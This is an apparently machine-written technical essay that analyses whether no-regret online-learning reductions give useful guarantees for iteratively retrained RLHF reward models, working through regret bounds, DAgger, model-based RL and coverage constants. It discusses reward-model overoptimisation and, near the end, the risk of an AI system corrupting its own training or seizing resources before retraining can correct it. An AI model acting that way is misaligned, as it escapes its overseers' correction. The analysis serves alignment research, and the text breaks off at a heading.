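# Do no-regret reductions give meaningful guarantees for iteratively retrained reward models?

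## The retraining loop, regret, and what a reduction promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a large language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. Further training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Researchers treat the policy as a distribution over responses to each prompt. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly refit the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses and then train the policy against the new reward model.

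Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies a learner that repeatedly makes a decision and then observes its loss. Together with game theory, it provides theorems for loops of this kind. A typical theorem shows that if the learner has no regret, meaning that its average loss comes close to that of the best single decision in hindsight, then some policy in the sequence, or a mixture of them, performs well. Such a theorem is called a reduction because it turns success at one problem (achieving low regret) into success at another (finding a good policy). Real retraining loops may run for only a few rounds, rely on reward models that are never quite right, and normally end with the release of the final policy alone. How useful a reduction is under those conditions depends on exactly what it bounds.

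### Iterated RLHF step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop as an algorithm. It starts from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. Round t then runs as follows.

1. The latest policy generates two responses, y and y′, to each prompt x in a set.
2. A labeller marks which of the two is better.
3. Developers fit a reward model r_t to the labels.
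4. They train a new policy π_t to raise the score that r_t gives, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the starting model.
5. The new policy becomes the latest policy, and the next round begins at step 1.

Step 3 usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers y to y′ to the difference between two scores:

Probability(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

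If one response scores two points higher than another, the model gives a 0.88 probability that the labeller will prefer it. Fitting minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response and 2.13 otherwise. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

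*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that human labels themselves follow this formula for some true reward r*. Realizability means that some reward model in the class predicts human preferences exactly, and misspecification means that none does.

The penalty in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the two policies agree. Training tries to maximise

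average of r_t(x, y) over the policy's responses − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number η is the tilt: the larger it is, the further the policy moves from its reference toward high scores. The exact maximiser has a simple form,

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(η · r_t(x, y))

so each extra point of score multiplies a response's odds by e^η. The reinforcement learning algorithms that developers run in step 4 only approximate this policy.

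Developers retrain reward models because optimising a policy against a fixed one moves the policy's responses away from the data on which that reward model was accurate. As Wolf and colleagues explain, the first reward model learns from the initial policy's responses, but optimisation then moves the policy toward different responses, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

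Under the exponential formula, this can happen quickly. Suppose that one response in a thousand from the reference policy has an odd feature, and that the reward model overrates the feature by one point but otherwise scores all responses equally. Among 1,000 labelled pairs, about two compare a response with the feature to one without it, which is too few to correct the error. At η = 10, training multiplies the odds of responses with the feature by about 22,000, so they make up 96 per cent of the policy's output. A fresh batch of 1,000 pairs from the new policy then contains about 83 of the comparisons that expose the error. In the intermediate state, scores rise without a matching gain in what people want. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and several groups have measured it.

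### Regret

The online protocol is a bare version of such a loop. In round t the learner chooses a decision z_t. Only then does it see the loss function ℓ_t, which gives the cost of every decision it could have made, and it pays ℓ_t(z_t). Then it chooses again. After T rounds its regret is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ_t(z_t) − min over z of Σ ℓ_t(z)

with both sums running over all T rounds. The first sum is what the learner paid. The second is what it would have paid with the best single decision, held fixed throughout and picked with full knowledge of the losses. An algorithm is a no-regret algorithm if Regret_T / T goes to zero as T grows.

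Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. Each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. If the numbers are widely scattered, every guesser's total loss is large, so a large loss isn't evidence of bad play. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed guess, which is the least that anyone repeating one guess could have incurred. The definition doesn't require the numbers to come from a stable source.

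Regret theory allows the losses to depend on the learner's decisions, as Hazan (2019) points out in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*. This makes it a candidate for analyzing RLHF, where this round's reward model shapes the policy and so the responses that people will label next. But regret compares the learner with the best fixed decision on the losses that occurred. Had the learner used that decision from the start, other losses might have occurred, and regret doesn't account for those.

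### Follow-the-leader and its repair

The obvious strategy is follow-the-leader, which chooses in each round whatever would have done best on all past rounds. In the guessing game, the leader is the average of the numbers so far, and Orabona proves that this strategy has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the adversary does. The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one who includes the current round's number in the average before guessing. A lemma that Hannan published in 1957 shows that this imaginary learner never has positive regret. The real learner's average is one round behind, but one new number shifts an average of t numbers by at most 1/t, so the extra loss in each round shrinks like 1/t and the total grows logarithmically with T.

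The argument fails when the leader can change sharply from one round to the next. In Hazan's example, the learner picks a decision z between −1 and 1, and the losses are linear. The loss is z/2 in the first round, then alternates between −z and z, starting with −z. If the learner opens with 0, play proceeds as follows.

| Round | Loss function | Leader's choice | Loss paid | Sum of losses so far | Next leader |
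|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z/2 | 0 | 0 | z/2 | −1 |
| 2 | −z | −1 | 1 | −z/2 | 1 |
| 3 | z | 1 | 1 | z/2 | −1 |
| 4 | −z | −1 | 1 | −z/2 | 1 |

Follow-the-leader incurs the maximum loss in every round after the first. A learner that stayed at 0 would have incurred no loss. After 100 rounds the regret is 99.5, and the average regret approaches 1 instead of 0.

Follow-the-regularized-leader adds a stabilising penalty, so it chooses the z that minimises the sum of past losses plus, for example, λz²/2. In the alternating game the sum of past losses is always z/2 or −z/2, so it now chooses −1/(2λ) or 1/(2λ). With 100 rounds and λ = 10, these choices are −0.05 and 0.05, and the total regret falls from 99.5 to about 5.5.

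A much heavier penalty would do even better in this game but worse in others. If every loss were z, the right decision would be −1, and a learner with λ = 10 would need ten rounds to get there, with a total regret of 5.5 again. A penalty weight of about √T balances the risk of jumping about against the risk of moving too slowly. Orabona shows that, for convex losses of bounded slope, follow-the-regularized-leader with a penalty that grows this way has regret of order √T, so its average regret is of order 1/√T. No algorithm has a better rate in general. Hazan proves this with losses drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so the limit holds even without an adversary.

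Curvature in the losses can replace the penalty. A loss function is strongly convex if it bends upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, as squared loss does but a linear loss does not. According to *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021), plain follow-the-leader has regret of order log T on strongly convex losses, but its regret can grow in proportion to T on linear ones. In the strongly convex case, average regret is therefore of order (log T)/T, or roughly 1/T. Cutting average regret to a tenth then takes somewhat more than ten times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many at the slower 1/√T rate.

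The log loss of a reward model falls between the two cases. Its curvature as a function of the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.0025 when p is 99.75 per cent. If the reward model is linear in its parameters, the loss is also flat in every parameter direction in which the compared responses do not differ. A penalty on the size of the parameters restores the missing curvature. For a neural network, the loss is not convex in the parameters, so these rates do not apply directly.

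### Averaged play in zero-sum games

A second family of theorems concerns two learners who respond to each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the row player pays the column player the amount in the cell. Both may randomise, with probabilities p over rows and q over columns, and the expected payment f(p, q) is linear in each. The pair (p, q) is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and an ε-equilibrium if neither can gain more than ε by doing so.

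In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) derived equilibria from low regret. Their row player keeps a weight on each row and, after every round, multiplies it by a factor that gets smaller as the loss that row would have incurred gets larger. With n rows and losses between 0 and 1, the player's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. Hazan derives the same kind of update from follow-the-regularized-leader with an entropy penalty, and the KL-penalised policy in step 4 of RLHF has the same exponential form. Freund and Schapire set this learner against an opponent who always makes the most damaging reply. From the regret bound alone, they proved von Neumann's minmax theorem, which states that it makes no difference in such a game which player commits first. They also showed that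 the two players' average strategies approximately solve the game.

Orabona gives the version with two learners. Suppose that over T rounds the row player's average regret is at most ε₁ and the column player's is at most ε₂. Then the averages of their strategies over those rounds, p̄ and q̄, form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-equilibrium.

The proof takes four lines. Let A be the average payment over the T rounds.

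- Because f is linear, a fixed p played against q_1, …, q_T costs f(p, q̄) on average. The row player's low regret therefore means A ≤ min over p of f(p, q̄) + ε₁.
- In the same way, the column player's low regret means A ≥ max over q of f(p̄, q) − ε₂.
- Putting the two together, max over q of f(p̄, q) ≤ min over p of f(p, q̄) + ε₁ + ε₂.
- The payment f(p̄, q̄) lies between the minimum and the maximum, so neither player can improve on it by more than ε₁ + ε₂.

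According to Orabona, game theorists knew results of this kind in the 1950s, though nobody had published them. The proof works for any no-regret algorithms, and neither player has to know what the other is doing.

The theorem requires a single payoff that the first player tries to lower and the second tries to raise. Ordinary iterated RLHF lacks that structure, because step 3 lowers the log loss on labels while step 4 raises the score. To use the theorem, a designer has to set up training as a zero-sum game. The conclusion also concerns averages, and for language models p̄ corresponds to a mixture that picks one of the past policies at random and follows it.

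### Prediction regret and performance regret

Two different regrets run through the same retraining loop, and a bound on one is not a bound on the other.

For prediction regret, the decision in round t is the reward model r_t, and the loss is r_t's log loss on fresh comparisons of responses from π_t, the policy trained against r_t. The loss excludes the labels used to fit r_t, because low loss on those labels is weak evidence that r_t is accurate on the new policy's responses. Prediction regret is the total of these losses over all rounds minus the total for the best single reward model in the class on the same comparisons.

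Performance regret is the total shortfall of the policies π_1, …, π_T against the best policy, measured by the true reward r*. Xiong and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the average reward, so a policy's value is J(π) = average r* − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The shortfall in round t is J of the best policy minus J(π_t). Nobody running the loop can compute this shortfall, because nobody observes r*.

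Prediction regret can be zero while performance regret grows without limit. Suppose three kinds of answer have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the policies almost never produce the third kind. A reward model that scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third a 0 predicts every label in the data as well as any model could. Training against it never raises the share of the third kind, so in every round the policy's plain average reward is about 2 points or more below that of the best policy. Theorists describe this danger with a coverage constant, the largest ratio between how often a comparison policy gives a response and how often the data source does. That ratio is very large in this example.

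A reward model's prediction regret can also grow steadily without harming the policy. If 90 per cent of people prefer one answer to another and the reward model puts the figure at 60 per cent, its expected log loss is 0.23 nats per label higher than a correct model's, and the regret accumulates with every label. But the model still ranks the two answers correctly, so a policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer loses nothing.

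Low prediction regret does not imply good prediction. If every reward model in the class predicts poorly on the responses that the loop produces, a learner can match the best of them and still predict poorly. The excess loss of that best model is the modelling error, and more rounds of retraining do not remove it.

### Three things to ask of a bound

A reduction connects the two regrets by adding assumptions. Its conclusion often has the shape

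shortfall of a policy ≤ conversion factor × (average prediction regret + modelling error)

and a bound of this shape is what Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved for policies that learn to copy an expert. Someone who wants to rely on such a result for a retrained reward model has to know whether it covers the policy that goes into use, whether it is small after the number of rounds actually run, and whether the standard of comparison is any good.

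Developers normally deploy the last policy, but the theorem of Ross and colleagues applies to the best policy in the sequence or to one picked at random. The averaged-play theorem applies to the players' average choices, which can approach an equilibrium while their actual choices never settle. The last policy can be much worse than the average. For example, an average shortfall of 0.1 over four rounds could mean three perfect policies followed by one that falls short by 0.4.

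The number of rounds, T, matters because the theory describes what happens as T grows, and retraining a language model is expensive. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of each variant they tested. At T = 4, Orabona's bound for the guessing game allows an average regret of 2.4, although the loss on a single guess is at most 1. The bound falls to 0.22 after 100 rounds. Freund and Schapire's bound with 1,000 strategies exceeds 1 at four rounds, so it guarantees nothing, and it needs about 1,500 rounds to reach 0.1. A real learner may do far better than these worst-case figures, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the theorem. Collecting more labels in each round makes each round's loss less noisy but doesn't tighten these bounds, because it doesn't increase T.

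Zero regret means doing as well as the comparator. For prediction regret, the comparator is the best reward model in the class on the data that the loop itself generated. For performance regret, it is the best policy under whatever measure the theorem adopts. If that measure includes a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the tilt η. When η is close to zero, the best policy is nearly the reference policy, so a loop that never improved on its starting point would have almost no regret.

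## The case for: refitting on all past data as follow-the-leader

Developers who refit the reward model on all past preference labels each round are running an online learning algorithm called follow-the-leader, because each refit selects the model with the lowest total log loss on all past comparisons. If the refit also penalises large parameters, the algorithm is follow-the-regularized-leader. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward-learning step of online RLHF this way, as a regularized log-loss fit to the preferences from every round so far. Wolf and colleagues also describe fitting only the newest labels, which is a different algorithm.

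The case for trusting the pooled refit depends on two robotics results from 2011 and 2012, which show that low regret on pooled data leads to good behaviour even if no model in the learner's class is correct. A similar bound holds for reward models, and putting numbers into it shows how accurate a reward model must be for the bound to be informative.

### Imitating an expert

Ross and colleagues proved their 2011 theorem for an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which addresses a weakness of plain imitation learning. In plain imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Once the policy acts on its own, a small mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached. It has no training data for that state, so it is likely to make another mistake.

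If the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, and the task lasts K steps that each have a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to K²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, this bound is 100, the highest total cost possible. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen, the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

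DAgger runs the learned policy, records what the expert would have done in each state the policy visited, and refits on these and all earlier examples. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states it visits, its extra cost is at most uKε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert then takes over. When u is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. When even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as K and the improvement disappears.

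The proof depends on defining any policy's loss in each round as its rate of disagreement with the expert in the states that the current policy visits. The current policy's loss is therefore its error rate in its own states, which is the error rate that the uKε bound uses. Low regret keeps the average of these losses close to the loss of the best fixed policy on the pooled states. At least one policy in the sequence does no worse than the average, so it has a low error rate in the states it visits. This requires on the order of uK rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

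In a kart-racing game, a policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In handwriting recognition the gain was smaller, with accuracy rising from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. The learner's predictions there affected only one part of its later input, the previous letter, so its mistakes changed the data much less.

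### Fitting a model and optimising against it

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extended the method to a problem closer to RLHF. The learner fits a model of how a physical system moves from one state to the next, then computes a policy with a low total cost under that model. "Agnostic" means the guarantee doesn't assume that the class of models the learner chooses from contains a correct one.

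The simplest method, called Batch, collects transitions once from an exploration source ν, fits a model and optimises a policy against it. Its error bound grows with the coverage constant of the resulting policy, which here compares how often that policy and ν visit each state and action. This constant is not known in advance, and optimisation tends to make it large. Where ν supplies little data, the model may badly underestimate costs, and the optimised policy then visits those regions more often. A policy trained against a fixed reward model shifts toward responses the model overrates for the same reason.

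The iterative algorithm repeats three steps.

1. It collects a batch of transitions, half of them from ν and half from running the current policy.
2. It adds the batch to all earlier data and refits the model.
3. It computes a new policy against the new model.

Any no-regret algorithm can take the place of the refit in step 2. Their main result, Theorem 4.1, bounds the total expected cost J of the averaged policy, and the best policy in the sequence costs no more than that:

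J(averaged policy) ≤ J(π′) + optimisation error + c · H · (modelling error + average regret)

- The comparison policy π′ can be any policy at all.
- The optimisation error is how much cheaper π′ is than the computed policy when the current model supplies the predictions, averaged over rounds. It is zero or less if the computed policies are optimal for their models.
- The coverage constant c is that of π′ relative to ν.
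- H converts errors about the next state into errors in total cost. It equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the cost per step, where γ is the factor by which each further step into the future counts for less.
- The modelling error and the average regret now refer to dynamics models and the pooled data from all rounds.

In the theorem, prediction error is the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Samples do not reveal this distance, so Ross and Bagnell also state the theorem for log loss. They use the bound that the L1 distance is at most √(2 · KL), where the KL divergence is the model's excess log loss.

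The learned policy's coverage constant no longer appears, because half of every batch comes from that policy. The other half, the exploration data, keeps the model accurate where π′ would go. Ross and Bagnell regard the even split as crucial. If exploration data made up a small share of the pool, a refit could make the model less accurate on that data in exchange for a slightly better fit to the rest, and the loop could settle on a mediocre policy.

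They tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The tasks were hovering, with and without a delay in the controls, and flying four circles with the nose pointing inward. The models were linear, and with the delay, no model based on the current state could be correct. Each algorithm ran for 50 or 100 rounds, with three choices of ν: noisy points along the desired path, an expert controller, and the expert with added noise. The iterative method beat Batch on every task with every choice of ν, and Batch produced good hovering with only one choice in each setting. An earlier algorithm that used expert data only in the first round improved at first, then plateaued, which supports continuing to use ν after the first round.

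These experiments tested the newest policy after each round, but the theorem covers the averaged and best policies. The bound also applies to the last policy if the policies' behaviour converges, though Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee convergence.

Even for control problems, the theorem can be weak. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, H is 9,900, although two policies' total costs can differ by at most 100. Even with perfect coverage, the prediction error must be below about 0.01 for the bound to be tighter than that maximum. The factor H does not apply to reward models if a whole response counts as a single decision, as in standard analyses of RLHF.

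### The argument for reward models

Published work comes close to a version for reward models. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) added reward learning to an algorithm of the Ross and Bagnell type. In the limit, the algorithm finds a good policy if the exploration source resembles a good policy's behaviour, the planner works well, the dynamics and reward learners both have no regret, and the reward class contains a model with low error on the states that the learned dynamics produce. However, the rewards are numbers from the environment rather than people's preferences.

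Talvitie's experiments show why a reward model should be accurate on the states the planner uses, which come from the learned dynamics. In a small shooting game, the dynamics model could not draw explosions correctly. A hand-written reward function that was correct for every real screen failed because it relied on detecting explosions, which never appeared in the model's predictions. Planning with a reward model trained on the faulty predicted screens worked about as well as planning with a perfect model.

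In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) train a language model by drawing one response from the current policy and one from a base distribution, then fitting the policy itself to the difference in reward. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy that the collected data cover. Their algorithm takes the reward as given and does not refit it.

The bound that follows is therefore a new derivation that adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to preference labels. It requires one change to iterated RLHF. Developers draw one response, y, from a fixed source ν and the other, y′, from π_t, the policy trained against r_t, instead of drawing both from the current policy. A person labels the pair, and the next refit uses all the pairs so far. Each pair contains one response from each source, so the even split between ν and π_t is automatic.

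Assume labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some true reward r*, which need not belong to the reward model class. For a given prompt x, let Δ*(y, y′) = r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) be the true reward difference, and let Δ_t(y, y′) be the same difference under r_t. Let π′ be any comparison policy and c its coverage constant relative to ν.

The true advantage of π′ over π_t is the average of Δ* when y comes from π′ and y′ from π_t. It splits into two parts:

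average of Δ* = average of Δ_t + average of (Δ* − Δ_t)

The average of Δ_t is how much higher π′ scores than π_t under r_t. This is the optimisation error of round t, and it is zero or less if π_t maximises the score. The remaining part is at most the average size of the error |Δ* − Δ_t|. Replacing π′ by ν as the source of y changes this average by a factor of at most c. The response y′ already comes from π_t, so it requires no such factor. Hence

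advantage of π′ over π_t ≤ optimisation error + c · (average |Δ* − Δ_t| on the labelled kind of pair)

Nothing has yet depended on how r_t was chosen. That choice matters once the bound runs over all T rounds. Prediction regret and modelling error now refer to these mixed pairs, and together they make up the average excess log loss of r_1, …, r_T over the true reward:

modelling error + average prediction regret

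The earlier example with three kinds of answer shows how ν helps. In that example, a reward model that scored the best kind 0 instead of 3 had no prediction regret, because the policies almost never produced it. Suppose now that ν produces the best kind 5 per cent of the time and that π_t gives answers worth 1. When these two answers are compared, people prefer the better one 88 per cent of the time, while the faulty reward model predicts 27 per cent. This error adds 0.83 nats to the expected loss on each such pair, or about 0.04 nats averaged over all pairs. A no-regret learner can't keep making it if the class contains a reward model that avoids it.

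### From log loss to reward points

Excess log loss still has to become an error in reward. On a single pair it equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap between the two probabilities by √(KL/2). To convert the gap into reward points, suppose that no difference, true or modelled, exceeds a cap B. Between −B and B, the curve that turns score differences into probabilities has a slope of at least 1/s, where

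s = 2 + e^B + e^(−B)

so the error in the reward difference is at most s times the error in probability. Because the square root is concave, the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The result is

average advantage of π′ ≤ average optimisation error + c · s · √((modelling error + average prediction regret) / 2)

The left side is also the mixture policy's shortfall against π′, since the mixture's expected reward is the average of the individual policies' expected rewards. At least one policy in the sequence does at least as well as the mixture.

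With B = 2, s is about 9.5. If optimisation is perfect, the excess log loss is 0.005 nats and c is 20, the bound is 20 × 9.5 × 0.05, or about 9.5 points. This bound is uninformative, because no two responses differ by more than 2 points. Yet the reward model is quite good, since near even odds an excess of 0.005 nats means its predicted probabilities are off by about five percentage points. If the excess is 0.0002 nats, an error of about one percentage point, and c is 2, the bound falls to 0.19 points.

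Part of this weakness comes from the proof. If we bound the average error by the root mean squared error before replacing π′ with ν, c becomes √c. If we then use the curvature of the log loss directly instead of Pinsker's inequality, s/√2 becomes √(2s).

| Derivation | Excess 0.005, c = 20 | Excess 0.0002, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, factor c | 9.5 | 0.19 |
| Pinsker, factor √c | 2.1 | 0.13 |
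| Curvature, factor √c | 1.4 | 0.09 |

The tightest version finally puts the harder case below 2 points, but a possible shortfall of 1.4 out of 2 is still little comfort.

Better proofs are unlikely to remove the √c. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied learners given a fixed set of numerical rewards, where the reward class has a mean squared error of at least ε. They constructed problems in which every learner has an expected shortfall of at least √(Cε)/48, where C is an upper limit on the coverage constant. These problems spread small errors over so many prompts that a learner can't tell from the data which of two responses is better for each prompt. The result assumes data collected in advance, so it doesn't strictly apply to a loop that keeps gathering labels from new policies, but the same difficulty arises with the labels from ν.

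A larger cap B also weakens the guarantee. The factor s rises to 57 at B = 4 and 405 at B = 6, because labels contain little information about the size of a difference when nearly everyone agrees. Published bounds for online RLHF that assume a correct class can have the same problem. One in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) contains the factor R · e^(2R), where R is the maximum size of the reward.

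This gives a weak ν a second drawback. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) compared training on pairs from the current policy with training on pairs that mix the current and initial policies. Training with mixed pairs stalled once the policy beat the initial model in 86 to 89 per cent of comparisons, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. According to the paper, the current policy wins so consistently that the labels carry little new information. A reward model can therefore still learn slowly from a source that satisfies the coverage condition.

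### The KL penalty and the choice of ν

The derivation is almost the same with the KL penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the reward is r* or r_t, so it cancels from the reward-error term and remains only in the optimisation error, which now compares penalised scores. The averaged policy still does at least as well as the individual policies do on average, because the KL divergence of a mixture is at most the average KL divergence of its components.

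The penalty also limits c when ν is the reference policy. According to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), if rewards lie between −M and M, the best penalised policy is at most e^(2ηM) times as likely as the reference to give any response. With M = 1, which matches B = 2, the limit on c is about 2 at a tilt of η = 0.35, about 20 at η = 1.5, and about 485 million at η = 10. A guarantee that relies on this limit alone is therefore useful only for policies that stay close to the reference.

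Often c is much smaller than that. If a share q of the reference policy's responses to every prompt earns the highest possible reward, c is at most 1/q for the best penalised policy, however large the tilt. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from ν and returns the one with the highest reward. It gives no response more than N times as often as ν does, so c is at most N. With c = 20, the bound compares the trained policies with policies that include best-of-20 sampling from ν.

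The strength of that standard depends on ν. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's response coverage as the number of samples it needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. If that number is 6, best-of-N misses the optimum on at most 6/N of prompts. If it is a million, best-of-20 is a weak standard, and a guarantee of coming close to it means little.

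Ross and Bagnell recommend choosing ν close to the behaviour of a near-optimal policy, such as an expert's. For text, coverage applies to each response separately, so one human-written answer per prompt covers only that exact text, and c is infinite for any policy that ever writes something else. A language model that samples many different good answers is therefore a better source for ν than a single human-written answer.

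ν doesn't have to cover every response. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that RLHF with bounded reward models needs coverage only of the policies worth competing with, while methods that fit the policy directly to a fixed set of preferences need coverage of all responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also proves a guarantee against covered policies, but it assumes that the true reward belongs to the model class. The regret argument doesn't need that assumption, but its guarantee includes the modelling error.

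### The cost of optimising the policy

The optimisation error deserves attention even though it is zero in theory. Huang and colleagues studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind common RLHF algorithms. They constructed a problem in which the starting model has a response coverage of at most 6, yet the number of training steps needed to come within ε of the optimum grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first collapses, and so does the training signal that would raise it again. The result holds with exact gradients and for every strength of KL penalty toward the starting model. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the most recent policy mitigates the problem.

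A policy stuck in this way has a large optimisation error in the bound, even if the reward model is perfect. But the theorem only requires π_t to score about as well as π′ under r_t, not to be optimal. Developers can check this when π′ is a best-of-N policy. They draw N responses from ν for each prompt, score them with r_t and average each prompt's highest score. No policy that picks one of the N responses can score higher, so the gap between this average and the average score of π_t is an upper limit on the optimisation error without the KL penalty.

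For control problems, *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) restructures the analysis to avoid computing an optimal policy for each learned model. If the exploration source covers the expert's behaviour, the computation grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas the computation for full planning can grow exponentially.

### Good policies, or no reward model that fits

Ross and Bagnell say their guarantee means that either the loop finds good policies or no model in the class has low error on the pooled data, in which case the developers need a better class. Batch has no such guarantee, because it can find a model that fits its training data well and still produce a bad policy.

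The same holds for reward models, provided the optimisation error and the prediction regret are small and ν covers a good policy. If the averaged policy still falls short, the cause is that no reward model in the class can fit the pooled comparisons perfectly, and collecting more labels for the same class won't change that. This doesn't settle whether the misfit comes from the network or from the way people form preferences.

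In the tightest form of the bound, with B = 2, perfect optimisation and no regret, a shortfall of half a point against a policy with c = 2 implies a modelling error of at least 0.0066 nats. With c = 20, the minimum falls to 0.0007 nats, which corresponds to errors of about two percentage points near even odds. Most developers would call that an excellent fit. The guarantee's "no reward model fits" case therefore includes many reward models that pass every ordinary test, so the guarantee rules out much less than its wording suggests.

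Such small misfits are also hard to detect. Developers observe the log loss of r_t on fresh labels, and most of it comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model can predict. If 75 per cent of people prefer one response in every pair, even the true reward has a log loss of 0.562 nats. A reward model with a loss of 0.567 would have the excess of 0.005 nats from the earlier example. But if the true level of agreement were 75.5 per cent, the unavoidable loss would be lower by about that much. To distinguish misfit from disagreement, developers would have to collect many labels for the same pairs.

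Prediction regret is easier to estimate. Developers can record the loss of each r_t on the new labels before refitting, and at the end compare the average of these losses with the average loss of a single reward model fitted to all of those labels. This measurement is more useful than the general theorems about regret. If average regret after T rounds were 1/√T nats, reducing it to 0.0002 would take 25 million rounds, and at a rate of 1/T it would still take 5,000. A loop of four rounds can have low regret, especially if it starts from a large set of labels, but developers have to measure the regret to know whether it is low.

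### Why the reaction of the data does not break the proof

Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same fixed distribution. Iterated RLHF violates this assumption in every round, but the regret argument doesn't require it, because the bound for follow-the-regularized-leader holds for convex losses even when they depend on the learner's earlier choices.

In *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) include this dependence in the problem definition by letting an opponent choose each loss function based on the learner's decisions. They prove that any no-regret algorithm leads to a policy whose value approaches the optimum, up to an error due to the limits of the policy class. As in the bound for reward models, the regret and the limits of the class appear as separate terms.

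Labelling only a sample of pairs adds a further error, but this error can be bounded because developers fix r_t and π_t before anyone labels the new pairs. The observed loss of r_t is therefore an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Ross and colleagues use this to bound the total sampling error for DAgger. With B = 2, the corresponding formula for reward models gives an allowance of about 0.08 nats for four rounds of 1,000 labels at 95 per cent confidence, sixteen times the 0.005 nats that already gave a weak guarantee. The formula is conservative, and Ross and colleagues expect that strongly convex losses would allow a tighter one.

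The way the data react to retraining does affect the bound, through the modelling error. This error depends on the responses the loop produces, so it cannot be calculated before training. It is small if the policies stay among responses that some reward model in the class can score well. Another loop with the same class and labellers may lead its policies to responses that no reward model in the class scores correctly, and its guarantee is then weak even with zero regret.

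## The case for: continual retraining when no single error matters much

The guarantee for pooled refitting weakens when no reward model fits people's preferences well. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set that difficulty aside and asked what retraining can achieve when the training objective is right. Suppose people care only about a system's average behaviour over long periods, and developers keep retraining it on the situations it meets. When those situations change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the total loss as it adapts is limited.

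Christiano calls such a setting low-stakes. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing serious failures in unfamiliar situations. When stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult decision, because they can train on those decisions as they arise. They still have to find a good objective, which in RLHF means a good reward model.

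### The stake, the delay and the target

In Christiano's definition, a system makes T decisions in sequence, so T counts individual decisions, not rounds of retraining. U_t(y) is the expected total utility if the system outputs y at decision t and from then on behaves like an aligned system, meaning one that does what people want.

- The stake ρ is the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to U_t.
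- The delay k is the number of decisions before new data take effect. When the system makes decision t + k, its training covers everything up to decision t.

The goal is for the system's total utility over T decisions to be within order ρk√T of an aligned system's. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision approaches zero as T grows.

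The stake of a decision includes its lasting consequences. A mistake that an aligned system could repair at the next decision does little harm, while an irreversible one may do a great deal. The quantity u in the DAgger bound of Ross and colleagues also includes lasting consequences, but with the expert rather than an aligned system making the later decisions. Low stakes also require that no AI system can quickly corrupt its training or seize resources from people. If a system tries, retraining has to change its behaviour before the harm becomes irreversible.

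### Adding up one-step differences

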